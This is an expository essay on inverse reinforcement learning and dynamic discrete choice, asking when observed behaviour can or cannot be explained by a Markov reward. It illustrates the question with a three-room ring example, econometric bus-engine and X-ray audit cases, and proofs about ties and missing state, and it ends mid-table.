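# Which observed behavior can no Markov reward explain?

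## What does it mean for a reward to explain behavior?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error. The agent's purposes are described by a single number, the reward, which it receives at every step and tries to collect as much of as it can over time. The usual kind is a Markov reward, which depends on where the agent is now and what it does there, not on how it got there. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) mentions that psychology, biology and economics rely on much the same notion, with a reward standing for the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the price of a solar panel.

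We can't observe the reward of a mouse or a motorist directly, so we have to infer it from behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed how to do this assuming the behavior is optimal. Econometricians have long done something similar, called dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers in both fields assume that the agent maximizes some reward, and then try to infer which one. Whether that assumption could ever turn out false depends a good deal on what "explain" means.

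### Three rooms in a ring

In a small example, three rooms numbered 1, 2 and 3 stand in a ring. An agent starts in room 1 and at each step must take one of two actions, which never fail. Clockwise moves it from room 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 to 1, and anticlockwise moves it the other way.

This is nearly a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of choice over time. An MDP has a set of states (the rooms), a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s (all of them 0 or 1 in the ring), a discount factor γ, and a reward r. The next state depends only on the present state and action. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls an MDP without its reward an environment. A unit of reward t steps ahead is worth γᵗ now. In the ring γ is 0.9, so a reward seven steps ahead is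 worth about half as much as the same reward now.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. It is stationary if it does not depend on time or history. With two actions in each of three rooms, the ring has eight stationary policies that leave nothing to chance. The value of a policy π is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from following it:

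V_π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

Suppose that being in room 2 gives a reward of 1 and being in any other room gives 0. An agent that always goes clockwise from room 1 is in room 2 at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on, so its value is 0.9 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁷ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.729), or about 3.32. If it instead stepped out of room 2 and came straight back each time, it would collect the reward at every second step rather than every third, for a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74. No policy has a higher value than that, so always going clockwise is not optimal under this reward.

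For larger problems one wants a method that does not compare whole policies one by one. The Bellman equation supplies it by splitting the future into the next step and everything after:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′), where the sum runs over s′ and V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) in state s.

The action value Q*(s,a) is what the agent gets by taking action a now and acting optimally from then on. A policy is optimal from every state exactly when it takes only actions with the highest Q* in each state. In the ring, with the reward in room 2, going clockwise from room 1 has an action value of 4.74 and going anticlockwise has 4.26, because the wrong turn delays the agent by one step.

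### What a reward may depend on

"Markov reward" covers three cases. A state-only reward r(s) depends only on the room, such as a reward for being in room 2. A state-action reward r(s,a) can also depend on the move, so it could give 1 for every clockwise step in any room. A transition reward r(s,a,s′) can also depend on where the agent lands, which matters when moves have uncertain results.

Within one environment, an agent that maximizes expected reward is affected only by the average reward for each action in each state, so replacing r(s,a,s′) with its average over the possible next states doesn't change which behavior is optimal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes this replacement and uses state-action rewards throughout. But the average depends on the transition probabilities, so it can differ in another environment.

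A reward that can depend on more things can fit more behavior. For an observer trying to explain behavior, the choice among the three forms of reward is an assumption about the agent. People who build a model often treat it as a formality, because extra states can absorb the difference. But the observer may have no data on those states, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They add that restricting the reward to states assumes that the action makes no difference to it, which may be false.

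A reward given only for the first visit to room 2 is not Markov in the ring, since the room number does not show whether the agent has been there before. It becomes Markov if we redescribe the states to include "room 2, first time" and "room 2, again". So the claim that no Markov reward fits some behavior is always relative to a list of states, which has to be fixed before looking at the data.

### Counting visits

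There is another way to compute a value, and most of the tests of reward maximization rest on it. Instead of following the agent and adding up rewards as they arrive, count how often it takes each action in each state, give later visits less weight, and bring in the rewards at the end. The weighted count is the occupancy measure:

d_π(s,a) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

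For the agent that always goes clockwise from room 1, the count looks like this.

| Room | Steps at which the agent is there | Clockwise | Anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 3, 6, … | 3.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 7, … | 3.32 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 5, 8, … | 2.99 | 0 |

The entries add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each entry by 1 − γ, so that the total is 1 and the entries can be read as frequencies (37, 33 and 30 percent). The entries also depend on each other. The agent can only enter room 2 from room 1, one step later, so the count for room 2 is 0.9 times the count for room 1.

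The value of the policy from the start state is now a plain weighted sum:

V_π = Σ r(s,a) · d_π(s,a), over all states and actions.

With a reward of 1 for room 2 and 0 elsewhere, the sum is 3.32, as before. The occupancy measure depends on the environment and the policy but not on the reward, so for a fixed policy the value is linear in the reward. This means that doubling the reward doubles the value, and adding two rewards together adds their values.

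Value is linear in the reward only while the policy stays fixed. From room 1, the best value is 4.74 if only room 2 gives a reward of 1, and by symmetry it is also 4.74 if only room 3 does. If both rooms give a reward of 1, the best value is 9, not 9.47, because no single path is best for both rewards.

What the observer gains is a simple form for every comparison. Policy π does at least as well as policy π′ when

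Σ r(s,a) · [d_π(s,a) − d_π′(s,a)] ≥ 0.

An observer who knows the environment can compute everything in the square brackets. Only r is unknown, and it enters linearly, so each comparison restricts the possible rewards to one side of a flat surface through zero. The rewards that satisfy every comparison are the ones that make π optimal, and they form a cone with its tip at the zero reward. Occupancy measures also help in finding the best policy for a known reward. This problem is awkward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that it becomes a linear program over occupancy measures.

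### Optimal, non-trivially optimal, strictly optimal

A constant reward, such as zero, makes all policies equally good, so it trivially explains any behavior as optimal. Amin and Singh list this first among their reasons why behavior can never fully determine a reward. "Some reward explains this behavior" can therefore mean at least three things, some much stronger than others.

An agent goes clockwise in rooms 1 and 2 and anticlockwise in room 3, so from room 1 it walks to room 2 and then moves back and forth between rooms 2 and 3 forever. The table shows the action values in each room under three state-only rewards, with clockwise first, anticlockwise second, and the agent's choice in bold.

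| Reward for rooms 1, 2, 3 | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | **0** / 0 | **0** / 0 | 0 / **0** |
| 0, 1, 0 | **4.74** / 4.26 | **5.26** / 5.26 | 4.26 / **4.74** |
| 0, 1, 0.1 | **5.16** / 4.74 | **5.74** / 5.65 | 4.75 / **5.26** |

All three rewards rationalize the policy, meaning that the policy is optimal under them. The zero reward does so trivially, because every policy is optimal under it. The reward of 1 for room 2 is non-trivial, because some policies are worse than others under it. It explains why the agent heads for room 2, but not why it leaves that room clockwise, since the other exit is just as good. The third reward breaks this tie by adding a small reward for room 3. It strictly rationalizes the policy, meaning that in every room the action the agent did not take is worse.

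A reward can vary without explaining any behavior. Suppose a reward gives 0.9 for each step that ends in room 2 and subtracts 1 for each step that starts there. The penalty always comes one step after the gain, so a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks it to 0.9 and the two cancel. Every policy starting from room 1 then has a value of exactly zero. This is why Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a reward trivial when it gives all the policies under consideration the same value, even if the reward isn't constant.

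A strict definition of explanation, under which the actions an agent never takes must be worse than the ones it takes, rules out empty explanations. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues assume that the observed policy takes every optimal action with some probability, so they can treat the actions it never takes as inferior. They note that without this assumption, the zero reward fits any policy. They also concede that the assumption may be demanding. For example, an agent with two equally good exits might always use the same one out of habit. They judge the harm from a mistake here to be mild for someone who wants to train a machine on the inferred reward. It could matter more for someone testing whether there is a reward at all, because behavior might fail the strict test only because two actions are equally good.

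Strictness also depends on what counts as an alternative. Abel and colleagues compare whole policies by their value from the start state. If an agent starts in room 1 and only moves between rooms 1 and 2, a second policy that differs only in room 3 has the same value from room 1 under every reward, so no reward can make either policy strictly better than the other. If we instead compare action values room by room, we can still say that a certain turn in room 3 would have been a mistake.

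### What the observer has to go on

That agent is also an example of how little a single trajectory, one recorded path of states and actions, may reveal. Its path 1, 2, 1, 2, … includes no choice made in room 3. Amin and Singh treat such a record as a partial policy, and a reward fits it if the missing choices can be filled in so that the whole policy is optimal. Missing choices therefore make it easier to find a reward that fits.

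Assuming that the whole policy is known makes the problem simpler but less realistic. Ng and Russell make this assumption for two of their three algorithms, and the third uses only a finite set of trajectories.

An experimenter can often learn more by changing the environment than by only watching the agent. Amin and Singh give the examples of a psychologist who moves a mouse from one maze to another and a researcher who asks a driver to cross several kinds of terrain. The reward is assumed to stay the same while the transition probabilities change. In the ring, one could rewire room 2 so that both exits lead to room 1 and see what the agent does. A reward would then have to fit the agent's behavior both before and after the change.

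Rankings are the richest data. Abel and colleagues consider someone who orders policies, or trajectories, from better to worse, and ask whether any Markov reward yields the same order. The eight policies of the ring allow 40,320 orders without ties, while watching an agent only identifies which of the eight it follows. A ranking therefore leaves many more ways for a reward to fail to fit. But rankings usually come from human judgments about behavior. People who train machines on comparisons show a human two examples of behavior and ask which is better, so a critic could fairly say that rankings test the judge rather than the agent.

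### What the hypothesis forbids

A testable restriction is a condition that observable behavior must meet if a hypothesis is true, and that some possible behavior fails. The term comes from economics. *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold* (Brown and Matzkin, 1996) derives conditions on market data by eliminating unobservable quantities from inequalities that mix the two. *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2014) shows that a theory's empirical content can always be expressed as axioms of one form, each of which rules out a certain combination of observations.

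The elimination step is necessary. In a separate paper, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya imagine testing the theory that a person maximizes some utility function by trying one function after another. This test can never refute the theory, because infinitely many functions remain after any finite number of failures. Trying rewards one by one has the same problem. But for a finite environment and a known policy, the comparisons with the other deterministic policies form a finite list of linear inequalities in r. Because they are linear, a computer can show that they have no solution of the required kind without trying any rewards. Afriat's theorem similarly makes it possible to test whether a consumer's purchases fit the theory without trying individual utility functions.

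The hypothesis that some Markov reward rationalizes a given policy is not testable on its own, because a constant reward satisfies every inequality on the list for any single policy. The hypothesis rules out behavior only with an added assumption: that the reward is non-trivial, that the actions not taken are worse, that the reward depends only on the state, or that the same reward must explain behavior in several environments.

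Allowing for mistakes works in the opposite direction. Kim and colleagues require only that behavior fall short of the optimum by no more than a stated amount. That is sensible for human data, but it lets more rewards count as explanations. For example, when room 2 gives a reward of 1, always going clockwise earns 3.32, while the best possible behavior earns 4.74. That reward is ruled out if the behavior must be optimal, but not if the tolerance is 1.5.

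## Does optimality rule out anything in a single environment?

Optimality in a single environment does not rule out any deterministic stationary policy, as long as the reward may depend on the action. Even if we exclude constant rewards and require the reward to strictly rationalize the policy, such a reward always exists and can be written in one line.

### Paying for the observed action

Suppose we know which action the agent takes in every state. Let the reward be 1 for that action and 0 for any other. An agent that follows the observed policy gets 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 with the ring's discount factor of 0.9. No policy can get more than 1 at a step, so none has a higher value. If the agent takes another action once and then returns to the observed policy, it gets 0 for that step and 10 from the next step on, which discounts to 9. The observed action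 therefore has an action value of 10 in every state, compared with 9 for any other action.

"Always clockwise" was a poor policy when only room 2 gave a reward. With a reward of 1 for each clockwise step, it is worth 10, and a wrong turn at the start lowers that to 9. These values don't depend on the layout of the rooms, so they would stay the same if we rewired the ring or added a thousand rooms whose doors jam at random.

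The reward for the observed action must be about the same in every state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions this kind of reward and allows any positive value for the observed action, but unequal values can fail to make the observed behavior optimal. If the reward for a clockwise step is 10 in room 2 and 1 in the other rooms, an agent in room 3 gets a higher return by turning back once (38.9) than by continuing clockwise (36.9).

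In their paper on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment, every stationary policy is optimal under some Markov reward. Their reward is 0 for the actions that the policy uses and −1 for the rest. They add that if the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one under this reward. That is true if we compare actions state by state, but not always if we compare only values from the start state. They adapted the idea from a similar 2018 result by Leike and colleagues, which covers policies and rewards that may depend on history.

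The proposition also covers random policies, but its result is weaker for them. If the agent sometimes leaves room 1 clockwise and sometimes anticlockwise, neither turn is penalized, so always turning clockwise would be just as good. If the agent takes every action in every state at least occasionally, the reward is zero everywhere, which is the constant reward again.

### Agents that choose at random

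People and animals rarely do the same thing every time, and a model in which one action is best can't account for that. A common remedy is to change what the agent maximizes. Under entropy regularization, the agent gets a bonus at each step for being unpredictable:

V_π(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + λ H(sₜ) ) ], where H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

H is the entropy of the agent's choice in that state. With two actions it is highest at fifty-fifty, where it equals 0.69, and it is zero if the agent always does the same thing. The number λ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy now gives every action some probability, and more to the better ones:

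π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ ).

Here Q and V are the optimal values with the bonus included. As λ shrinks to zero, the agent goes back to always taking a best action.

This seems to help, because a constant reward no longer explains everything. It makes all actions equally good, so the bonus decides, and the agent must choose evenly among them. An agent that goes clockwise 80 percent of the time needs a reward that is not constant. But Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that there is always one, and in fact a great many. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward makes that policy optimal and v its value:

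r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

There can't be more than one such reward, because the formula for the best policy determines it. Replacing Q by the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, taking logarithms, and solving for r gives the reward. It remains to show that v is the optimal value for this reward. With this reward, v satisfies the Bellman equation for the regularized problem, because the action probabilities add up to 1. To rule out a different solution, Cao and colleagues look at the state where the optimal value exceeds v by the most. They show that this largest excess is at most γ times itself, so it can't be positive. The same argument in the state with the largest shortfall shows that the optimal value is never below v.

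Suppose the agent in the ring goes clockwise with probability 0.8 in every room, and λ = 1. The table gives three rewards that produce exactly this behavior.

| Step | v = 0 everywhere | v = 10 everywhere | v = 1 in room 2, 0 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1, clockwise | −0.22 | 0.78 | −1.12 |
| Room 1, anticlockwise | −1.61 | −0.61 | −1.61 |
| Room 2, clockwise | −0.22 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Room 2, anticlockwise | −1.61 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
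| Room 3, clockwise | −0.22 | 0.78 | −0.22 |
| Room 3, anticlockwise | −1.61 | −0.61 | −2.51 |

Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the agent likes being in room 2 and dislikes walking there, while someone who saw only the first would conclude that it just prefers clockwise steps. Watching the agent in this ring, for however long, could not show which conclusion is right.

Many rewards can explain the same policy because a reward has more free parameters than a policy. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but a policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, which are the values of v. The ring has six rewards and three independent probabilities, so three numbers remain free. Rawat and Rust also treat the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about the transition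 probabilities as unknown. By their count, the ring would have 22 unknowns and still only three independent probabilities.

Setting v to zero gives the simplest of these rewards, λ times the logarithm of the observed probability. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator, though the reward does not make all policies equally good, which is another sense of "trivial". It fits perfectly, but it only restates the policy on a logarithmic scale. Cao and colleagues point out that a popular family of maximum-entropy methods for inferring rewards in effect takes v to be constant, and so treats the agent as short-sighted.

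The theorem doesn't cover behavior in which some action has a probability of exactly zero. With finite rewards, an entropy-regularized agent gives every action a positive probability, so such behavior would refute the model. But a finite record can't show whether an action's probability is zero or just very small.

### The same result in econometrics

Economists reached this point earlier, by a different route. In dynamic discrete choice models, the reward is r(s,a) plus a random shock for each action. The agent sees the shocks before choosing and always takes its best action, but its choices look random to an observer who sees only s. Rawat and Rust show that if the shocks follow the usual extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are the same as under entropy regularization. The bonus for unpredictability equals the average benefit that the agent gets from the shocks. They find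 this version easier to believe, since it is not clear why a person would care about entropy as such.

*Structural estimation of markov decision processes* (Rust, 1994) and *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) are the standard references for the negative result. It combines two claims. The model is not identified, meaning that many rewards fit the same data, and it has no empirical content, meaning that for any data, at least one reward fits. A model that is not identified can still be refuted if it has empirical content. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) explains why both claims hold for this model. If the reward for one action is fixed at zero in every state, then for any discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions reproduces the observed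 choice probabilities.

A small version of Rust's best-known application, in which a manager decides when to replace bus engines, illustrates the construction. An engine is either new or worn. Replacing it gives a new engine next month, and running the bus without replacing it gives a worn one. The manager replaces 10 percent of new engines and 50 percent of worn ones. We set the reward for replacing to zero.

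The logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities gives the difference between their action values. For a new engine, this difference is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, in favor of running over replacing, and for a worn engine it is zero. If the manager cares only about the present month, these are also the rewards for running. If the discount factor is 0.9, the choice probabilities imply that having a new engine next month is worth 1.45 more today than having a worn one. The rewards for running must make up for that loss, so they have to be 3.65 with a new engine and 1.45 with a worn one. The data therefore fit two managers exactly: a short-sighted one who sees no advantage in running a worn bus, and a far-sighted one who gives up a present gain to replace its engine.

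*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) gives a general explanation of why any discount factor fits the observed behavior equally well. Present rewards and future prospects depend on the same variables, so we can add to one whatever we subtract from the other.

Data can still contradict these models. The standard version assumes that the hidden shocks are independent over time, and Aguirregabiria and colleagues report that data on firms can easily reject this assumption. Firms differ in lasting ways that researchers don't measure. But this rejection counts against the assumption about the shocks, and a researcher can respond by adding a hidden, persistent state while still assuming that firms maximize.

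### Behavior that is only nearly optimal

Randomness could also come from mistakes. Stahl (2015), in *Nearly-Optimal Dynamic Programming and Behavioral Rules*, considers an agent that tends to pick better actions but often errs, and that allows for its own future errors when choosing an action. Every such agent follows a behavioral rule, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Stahl proves the converse, that every behavioral rule is the nearly optimal solution of some problem of this kind. To find the reward, he takes the logarithm of each action's probability as its value, up to scale and a constant, and subtracts the discounted value of what comes next.

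The only remaining restriction is that the agent must choose actions with the same probabilities whenever it is in the same state. Stahl notes that even this restriction disappears if the state includes the date.

Stahl concludes that economics "can and should dispense with the optimization interpretation of behavior". He argues that if every rule counts as nearly optimal, calling a rule nearly optimal adds nothing, and economists should look for whatever rules predict best. The proof supports the first claim better than the second, because it concerns one problem with fixed transition probabilities, and economists mostly want rewards in order to predict what people will do after something changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where very high taxes on new cars have varied little, so past behavior alone reveals little about what a lower tax would do. Economists there estimated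 people's preferences about cars and used them to predict choices under other taxes. They could not have done this with a rule that only lists what people do under the present tax. But their predictions depend on the assumptions that picked one reward out of the many that fit, and those assumptions can't be tested with the original data.

### Testing one named reward

The arguments so far depend on being free to choose the reward after seeing the behavior. If we have to name the reward first, optimality is a harder condition for the behavior to meet. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) applies this idea to privacy law. American health privacy rules let a physician share a patient's record for certain purposes, such as treatment. An auditor can see what the physician did but not why. The paper treats each purpose as a reward and tests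 whether the recorded actions could belong to an optimal plan for it.

In the paper's main example, a physician takes an X-ray and may send it to a private practice that he owns. The X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis 90 percent of the time. Otherwise the practice has to analyze it, and succeeds 80 percent of the time. A diagnosis gives a reward of 12. Suppose the record shows that the X-ray was clear and the physician sent it anyway before making the diagnosis. Sending it delayed the reward by a step, which lowers its value, so no optimal plan for treatment includes sending a clear X-ray. The auditor can conclude that the referral was not for treatment.

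The auditing algorithm does this for any finite record. It first finds the best possible value for the named purpose. Then it looks for redundant actions, which the agent could have replaced by stopping without losing any value. Ordinary optimality permits such actions if they don't lower the value, but Tschantz and colleagues reason that someone acting only for the purpose would not take them. Last, the algorithm solves the problem again with a penalty for departing from the record, large enough to make the agent repeat its recorded action in every state it visited. If the best value is now lower, no optimal plan could have produced the record.

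The same comparison shows that the clockwise agent in the ring is not maximizing its time in room 2. Three steps of the record are enough to show this, because they include the agent's choice in each room.

A record that passes the audit proves much less. If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was right for treatment, but a physician who cared only about referral income would also have sent it. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove that someone complied with such a rule. A failure counts against the purpose only if the rest of the auditor's model is correct. The physician could reply that the X-ray was harder to read than the auditor assumed.

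How much the test can refute depends on how strictly the law defines the purpose. Suppose the reward is treatment plus some share of profit, and each referral brings in 9. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting one step for the diagnosis lowers the return by 1.2. A weight of one seventh on profit is then enough to make sending the clear X-ray optimal. If the auditor may also add a reward of 1 for each action the physician actually took, every record would pass the test.

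### What has to be added

To test for optimality without specifying the reward, we have to exclude rewards that are built simply by rewarding the observed actions. Requiring the observed actions to be strictly optimal is not enough by itself, since such a reward already makes every other action worse. Strictness does rule out an agent that makes different choices in the same state, because those choices can't each be strictly better than the other.

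We can also restrict what the reward may depend on. If it can depend only on the room, we can no longer reward the agent for turning clockwise. Economists get a similar effect by assuming that some variable changes the agent's prospects but not its present reward. Abbring and Daljord show that this assumption can leave the model unable to explain some behavior.

We can also require the reward to account for more than one policy. A reward of 1 for each clockwise step makes "always anticlockwise" the worst of the ring's eight policies, with a value of zero. That reward doesn't fit a ranking that places this policy second, and we would need further work to find out whether any other reward fits the whole ranking.

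We can also change the environment and keep the reward. An agent rewarded for clockwise steps should keep making them wherever the doors lead. If it changes direction when we rewire the doors, a reward for clockwise steps doesn't explain its behavior. Cao and colleagues prove that an entropy-regularized agent's behavior in two sufficiently different environments can determine its reward up to a constant, which leaves very little room to adjust the reward to fit behavior in a third.

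## What follows if an agent chooses differently in the same state?

An agent that leaves a room clockwise on one visit and anticlockwise on the next is not strictly optimal. It can still be maximizing a Markov reward, but only if that reward makes the two exits equally good. The proof adds up the value an agent loses with each wrong move, and also covers agents that choose randomly or remember the past.

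### Adding up the losses

Let the gap of an action be the value that an agent loses by taking it once and acting optimally from then on:

Δ(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a).

The gap is zero for the best actions in a state and positive for all others. From the definition of Q*, the reward at step t is

r(sₜ,aₜ) = V*(sₜ) − Δ(sₜ,aₜ) − γ E[V*(sₜ₊₁)].

Now multiply by γᵗ, add up over all steps and take the expectation. The last term of each step cancels the first term of the next. Only V*(s₀) and the gaps remain, because discounting shrinks whatever is left over at the far end to zero. For any policy π, this gives

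V*(s₀) − V_π(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ Δ(sₜ,aₜ) ].

The left side is the total value the agent loses, and the right side is the discounted sum of its gaps. Since no gap is negative, the total is zero only if every gap that can occur is zero. So behavior is optimal from the start state exactly when, after every history with positive probability, the agent takes only actions with the highest Q* in the current state. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent picks its actions.

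We can check the formula on the agent that always goes clockwise when only room 2 gives a reward. Its only mistake is in room 3, where going clockwise has a gap of 0.474. Its discounted count of visits to room 3 is 2.99. Multiplying the two gives 1.42, which is the difference between the best value, 4.74, and the agent's own, 3.32.

Textbooks usually stress that some stationary, deterministic policy is always optimal. Dolgov and Durfee (2011) restate this result in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, noting that an agent can find such a policy by taking a best action in each state and breaking ties however it likes. This freedom creates a difficulty for an observer, because an agent may break a tie one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday without losing any expected reward.

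### What a tie can explain

Suppose an agent in the ring starts in room 1 and repeats the path 1, 2, 1, 3 forever. It leaves room 1 clockwise to room 2 on one visit and anticlockwise to room 3 on the next. In each of the other two rooms, it always takes the same action, which returns it to room 1.

A reward of 1 for being in room 1 rationalizes this path. The agent can't stay put, so it can be in room 1 at most every second step, and this path achieves that. Both exits from room 1 have an action value of 5.26. In rooms 2 and 3, returning to room 1 is worth 4.74 and going to the other outer room is worth 4.26. The reward is nontrivial, and it makes the observed action strictly better in rooms 2 and 3. No reward can do so in room 1, because both exits must have a gap of zero there.

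An agent that chooses randomly in every room is harder to explain. Suppose it goes clockwise 80 percent of the time in all three. If this is optimal under some reward, all the actions in each room must be equally good, so every policy is optimal and the reward is trivial. Random behavior can therefore refute the hypothesis that an agent maximizes a non-trivial Markov reward, if the agent sometimes takes every action in every state it could reach. With an entropy bonus, a non-trivial reward can fit this agent, but the bonus changes what the agent maximizes.

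How plausible is an exact tie? In the ring it requires that

r(1,clockwise) + 0.9 V*(2) = r(1,anticlockwise) + 0.9 V*(3).

If we drew the six rewards at random from a continuous range, this equation would hold with probability zero. Rawat and Rust have such typical rewards in mind when they write that the basic model cannot explain why people in the same observed state choose differently. Taken literally, their claim is too strong, because a tie does explain the different choices. Some ties are natural. The two exits from room 1 are mirror images, so an agent that only wants to be back in room 1 has no reason to prefer either. A tie between a long, steep road and a short, crowded one would be a much bigger coincidence.

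The rule also explains why some aims that involve mixing actions have no Markov reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If this is optimal, all three throws have the highest action value, so always playing rock is optimal too. No Markov reward can therefore make playing all three with equal probability the only optimal policy.

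Always playing rock does as well as any other strategy against an opponent who plays the three throws equally often whatever happens. It does badly against a person because the person notices and adapts. Their next throw then depends on earlier ones, so the earlier throws belong in the state.

### Breaking a tie with a small bonus

An exact tie can be tested because any bonus for one of the tied actions, however small, breaks it. Suppose an experimenter adds 0.01 to the reward for leaving room 1 clockwise. If the agent was indifferent before, the anticlockwise exit is now worth 0.01 less than the clockwise one, and an optimal agent should never use it again.

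If the agent chooses the clockwise exit gradually more often as the bonus for it grows, it was not just breaking a tie. In the discrete choice models that economists use, with random shocks of scale 1, an agent that splits its choices evenly between two equally good exits would choose the clockwise exit 52.5 percent of the time with a bonus of 0.1, 73 percent with a bonus of 1 and 95 percent with a bonus of 3.

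The test assumes that the agent notices and values the bonus, that the bonus changes nothing else the agent cares about, and that the agent is an exact maximizer. The last assumption matters because an agent that keeps alternating after the bonus of 0.01 loses only about 0.02 out of a possible 5.32, so an observer who allows for small mistakes would still count its behavior as optimal.

The bonus can also reveal an agent that deliberately mixes its actions. Skalse and Abate discuss agents that have several rewards and judge a policy by the smallest of its expected totals. Suppose an animal of this kind can eat or drink at each step, gaining one unit of food or one of water. With a discount factor of 0.9, always eating gives totals of 10 and 0, while tossing a fair coin gives expected totals of 5 and 5. The coin is better by the animal's standard because its smallest total is 5 rather than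 0. An observer could fit the coin tosses with a reward of 1 for either action, but this reward makes always eating just as good.

If the food increased from 1 unit to 1.01, the indifferent agent in the observer's model would start eating all the time. The real animal would eat slightly less often, 49.75 percent of the time, because it would need fewer meals to keep the two totals equal.

A limit on an expected quantity, such as delay, can have a similar effect. Dolgov and Durfee mention network operators who want to carry as much traffic as possible while keeping the average delay below a limit. Under limits like this, deterministic policies are in general no longer optimal. A network that randomizes its actions may therefore have a definite aim that is not just a Markov reward.

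### Something missing from the state

"The same state" means the same entry in the observer's list of states. The agent may be responding to something that isn't on the list, so the actions it chose may not be tied in value.

A deadline is the simplest case. Suppose the agent has exactly five steps, entering room 2 gives a reward of −1, and leaving it by either exit gives a reward of 3. From room 1, going clockwise into room 2 is worthwhile as long as at least two steps remain, because the agent loses 1 and then gains 3 on the next step. With one step left, the agent has no time to leave room 2 again, so it should go anticlockwise instead. One optimal path is 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 3. An observer who records only the room sees the agent leave room 1 clockwise twice and then anticlockwise, and may conclude that it is indifferent between the two directions. Once the state includes the number of steps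 left, each of these three choices is strictly best.

Memory can matter even without a deadline. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that can work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 because its pleasures are mostly immediate. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. A plan's total value is the value of its play plus the value of its work.

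| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But if the agent repeats the same calculation each morning, it will always decide to play today and start work tomorrow. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

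This problem has only one state, so the best plan takes two different actions in it. By the rule, a Markov reward that makes this plan optimal must make work and play equally good. Playing every day would then be optimal too, which is absurd given what the agent wants. On each day, the planned action is strictly better than the alternative, so the plan doesn't come from indifference.

Pitis repairs the model by adding one number per objective to the state. With 0.9 as the common discount factor, the weight on play is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 each day, while the weight on work stays at 1. Play is worth 0.5 on the first day, which is more than 0.3, and 0.28 on the second, which is less. In this example, the agent only needs to know how many days have passed, because the weight depends on nothing else, although Pitis says the agent must remember that it has played. It would need to remember its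 actions if the discount factors depended on them, which Pitis also allows.

Caution about risk is another ordinary aim that can require memory. Skalse and Abate consider someone who would rather have a guaranteed 5 than an even chance of 11 or nothing. Whether this person should accept a gamble can depend on how much they have already won, which the current state may not include.

### Private shocks

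The private shocks in discrete choice models are also a missing part of the state. Rawat and Rust write the full state as (s,ε), where s is what the observer records and ε is the list of shocks. With continuous shocks, ties between actions have probability zero, so the agent follows a deterministic policy on the full state.

Suppose the action value of going clockwise, excluding the present shocks, is 1.39 higher than that of going anticlockwise. The agent then goes anticlockwise only if the shock for that exit exceeds the clockwise shock by more than 1.39. If the shocks follow the usual extreme value distribution with a scale of 1, this happens on 20 percent of visits. In this model, the choice that looked random is a strict preference in a state that includes shocks we can't see.

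If the agent that alternates in room 1 chose according to evenly balanced shocks that were independent over time, as is usually assumed, the chance of perfect alternation over 20 further visits would be about one in a million. A tie or a memory explains such a regular pattern much better. The explanations also predict different responses to a small bonus for going clockwise.

| Explanation | Pattern of choices in room 1 | Effect of a small bonus for clockwise |
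|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | Any pattern | Always clockwise |
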